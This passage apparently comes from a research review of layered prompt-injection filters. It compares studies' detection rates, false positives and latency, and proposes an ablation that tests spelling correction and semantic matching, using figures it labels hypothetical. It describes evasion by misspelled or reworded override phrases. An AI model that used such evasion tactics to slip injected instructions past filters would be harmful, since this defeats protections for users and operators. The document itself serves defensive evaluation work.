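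*Hybrid Real-time Framework for Detecting Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Prakash, Lind and De La Cruz, reports a much smaller test, with 60 attacks and 56 benign prompts. A trained classifier caught 95% of attacks with no false positives, and adding phrase rules did not change either result. A third layer, which checks the model's behaviour, added one false positive and no detections. With only 56 benign prompts, the absence of false positives in the first two layers is weak evidence that their false positive rate is low.

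Rao and colleagues' program removes punctuation and reduces words to their basic forms, so it would turn "ignored" into "ignore" but leave "ignroe" unchanged. Prakash and colleagues pass the text to the classifier without cleaning it.

Other studies separate the layers' effects on attacks but not on legitimate users. *ResumeShield* (2026), about a filter for job applications, reports 94.4% detection and no false positives on 72 manipulated and 32 clean documents. Its ablation reports only the share of attacks that succeeded. In this test, 16.7% succeeded with all three filtering stages, and none succeeded with only a "fence" that separates the applicant's text from the instructions.

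*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% for its complete stack. Most false positives were harmless texts that sound like instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands. The system corrected some of the input filter's mistakes by also checking the model's answer, which a filter that only examines inputs cannot do.

### How much time each layer takes

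The CASCADE audit and the chatbot framework report how long their layers take. They used different hardware, so the times are comparable only within each system.

| System | Step | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | Stand-alone rules | 0.6 ms |
| CASCADE | Pipeline without language-model review | 11.6 ms |
| CASCADE | Pipeline, for inputs sent to the language model | 2,231 ms |
| Chatbot framework | Phrase search | 2.1 ms |
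| Chatbot framework | Semantic classifier | 18.4 ms |
| Chatbot framework | All layers | 61.2 ms |

Semantic matching took several times as long as phrase rules but was still too fast for a user to notice. Review by a language model was much slower. If a share $p$ of inputs goes to review, the average time is

$$t=(1-p)\,t_0+p\,t_1$$

where $t_0$ is the average time without review and $t_1$ the average with it. In the CASCADE test, $p$ was 32.56%, $t_0$ was 24 ms and $t_1$ was 2,513 ms, which gives 834 ms. If only 5% of inputs needed review, the average would be about 148 ms. The median hides this cost. It was 34 ms for the configuration with review, because most inputs never reached the language model.

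Rao and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds for their best stack. If this is the time for one prompt, as their definition suggests, it is far too slow for a chatbot. None of these studies gives a time for spelling correction.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test that switches spelling correction and semantic matching on and off separately and counts how many benign inputs each combination rejects. A search of arXiv papers since June 2025 found none, though one may exist elsewhere.

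Some studies do part of a full ablation or audit. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) compares two systems that differ only in whether nine phrase patterns screen the prompt, so any difference in results must come from those patterns or from chance. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) counts false positives on harmless passages that resemble attacks. But it combines Unicode normalisation with removing hidden page elements and changing the prompt, so the combined result does not show the effect of normalisation alone.

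Four conditions would be enough to fill the gap. All four would include character normalisation and a phrase list, so that their effects are not attributed to either layer under test.

| Condition | Text to be checked | Checks | Hypothetical detection rate | Hypothetical false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Phrase list | 30% | 0.5% |
| 2 | Corrected | Phrase list | 50% | 1.0% |
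| 3 | Original | Phrase list and semantic matcher | 70% | 1.5% |
| 4 | Corrected | Phrase list and semantic matcher | 85% | 2.6% |

The experiment would measure whether the effect of correction depends on the matcher. If $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the false-positive rates, this interaction is

$$(f_4-f_3)-(f_2-f_1)$$

In the example, correction adds 0.5 percentage points of false positives without the matcher and 1.1 points with it, so the interaction is 0.6 points. Someone who tested each layer separately and added the effects would expect the full filter to have a false-positive rate of 2.0%, but its rate is 2.6%. For detection, the interaction is −5 points because the two layers catch some of the same attacks.

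The test should contain attacks with changed spelling, with changed wording, with both and with neither. Its benign texts should include ordinary messages, questions about prompt injection, code, names and technical terms, each with and without typing errors. The researchers would have to misspell attacks and benign texts in the same way. Otherwise the misspellings could reveal the correct label, as CASCADE's wrappers did. They would also have to keep every version of a test text out of the reference set and the data used to choose thresholds.

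The researchers could then use the same threshold in conditions 3 and 4 to measure the effect of adding a corrector to an existing matcher. They could also set a separate threshold for each condition, chosen to give the same false-positive rate on other benign texts, to measure whether correction helps more than lowering the threshold. In both comparisons, they should report referred and blocked inputs separately.

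The number of benign texts matters more here than in most of the tests above. With 10,000 benign texts and a false-positive rate of 1%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. With 224, as in the chatbot framework's test, it is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect of correction in the example. Every condition would receive the same texts, so the researchers could also count the decisions that the corrector changed and read the benign texts that it caused the filter to reject.

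An additional run with perfectly corrected text could show the most that any corrector might achieve, much as substitution did for BARBICAN's arbitrator. If the researchers create the misspellings themselves, they know the correct words and can give this text to the matcher. If the matcher does hardly better on it than on the misspelled version, a more accurate corrector would not help much. If it does much better, comparing these results with the real corrector's would show how much the corrector's mistakes reduce detection and how many false positives they cause.
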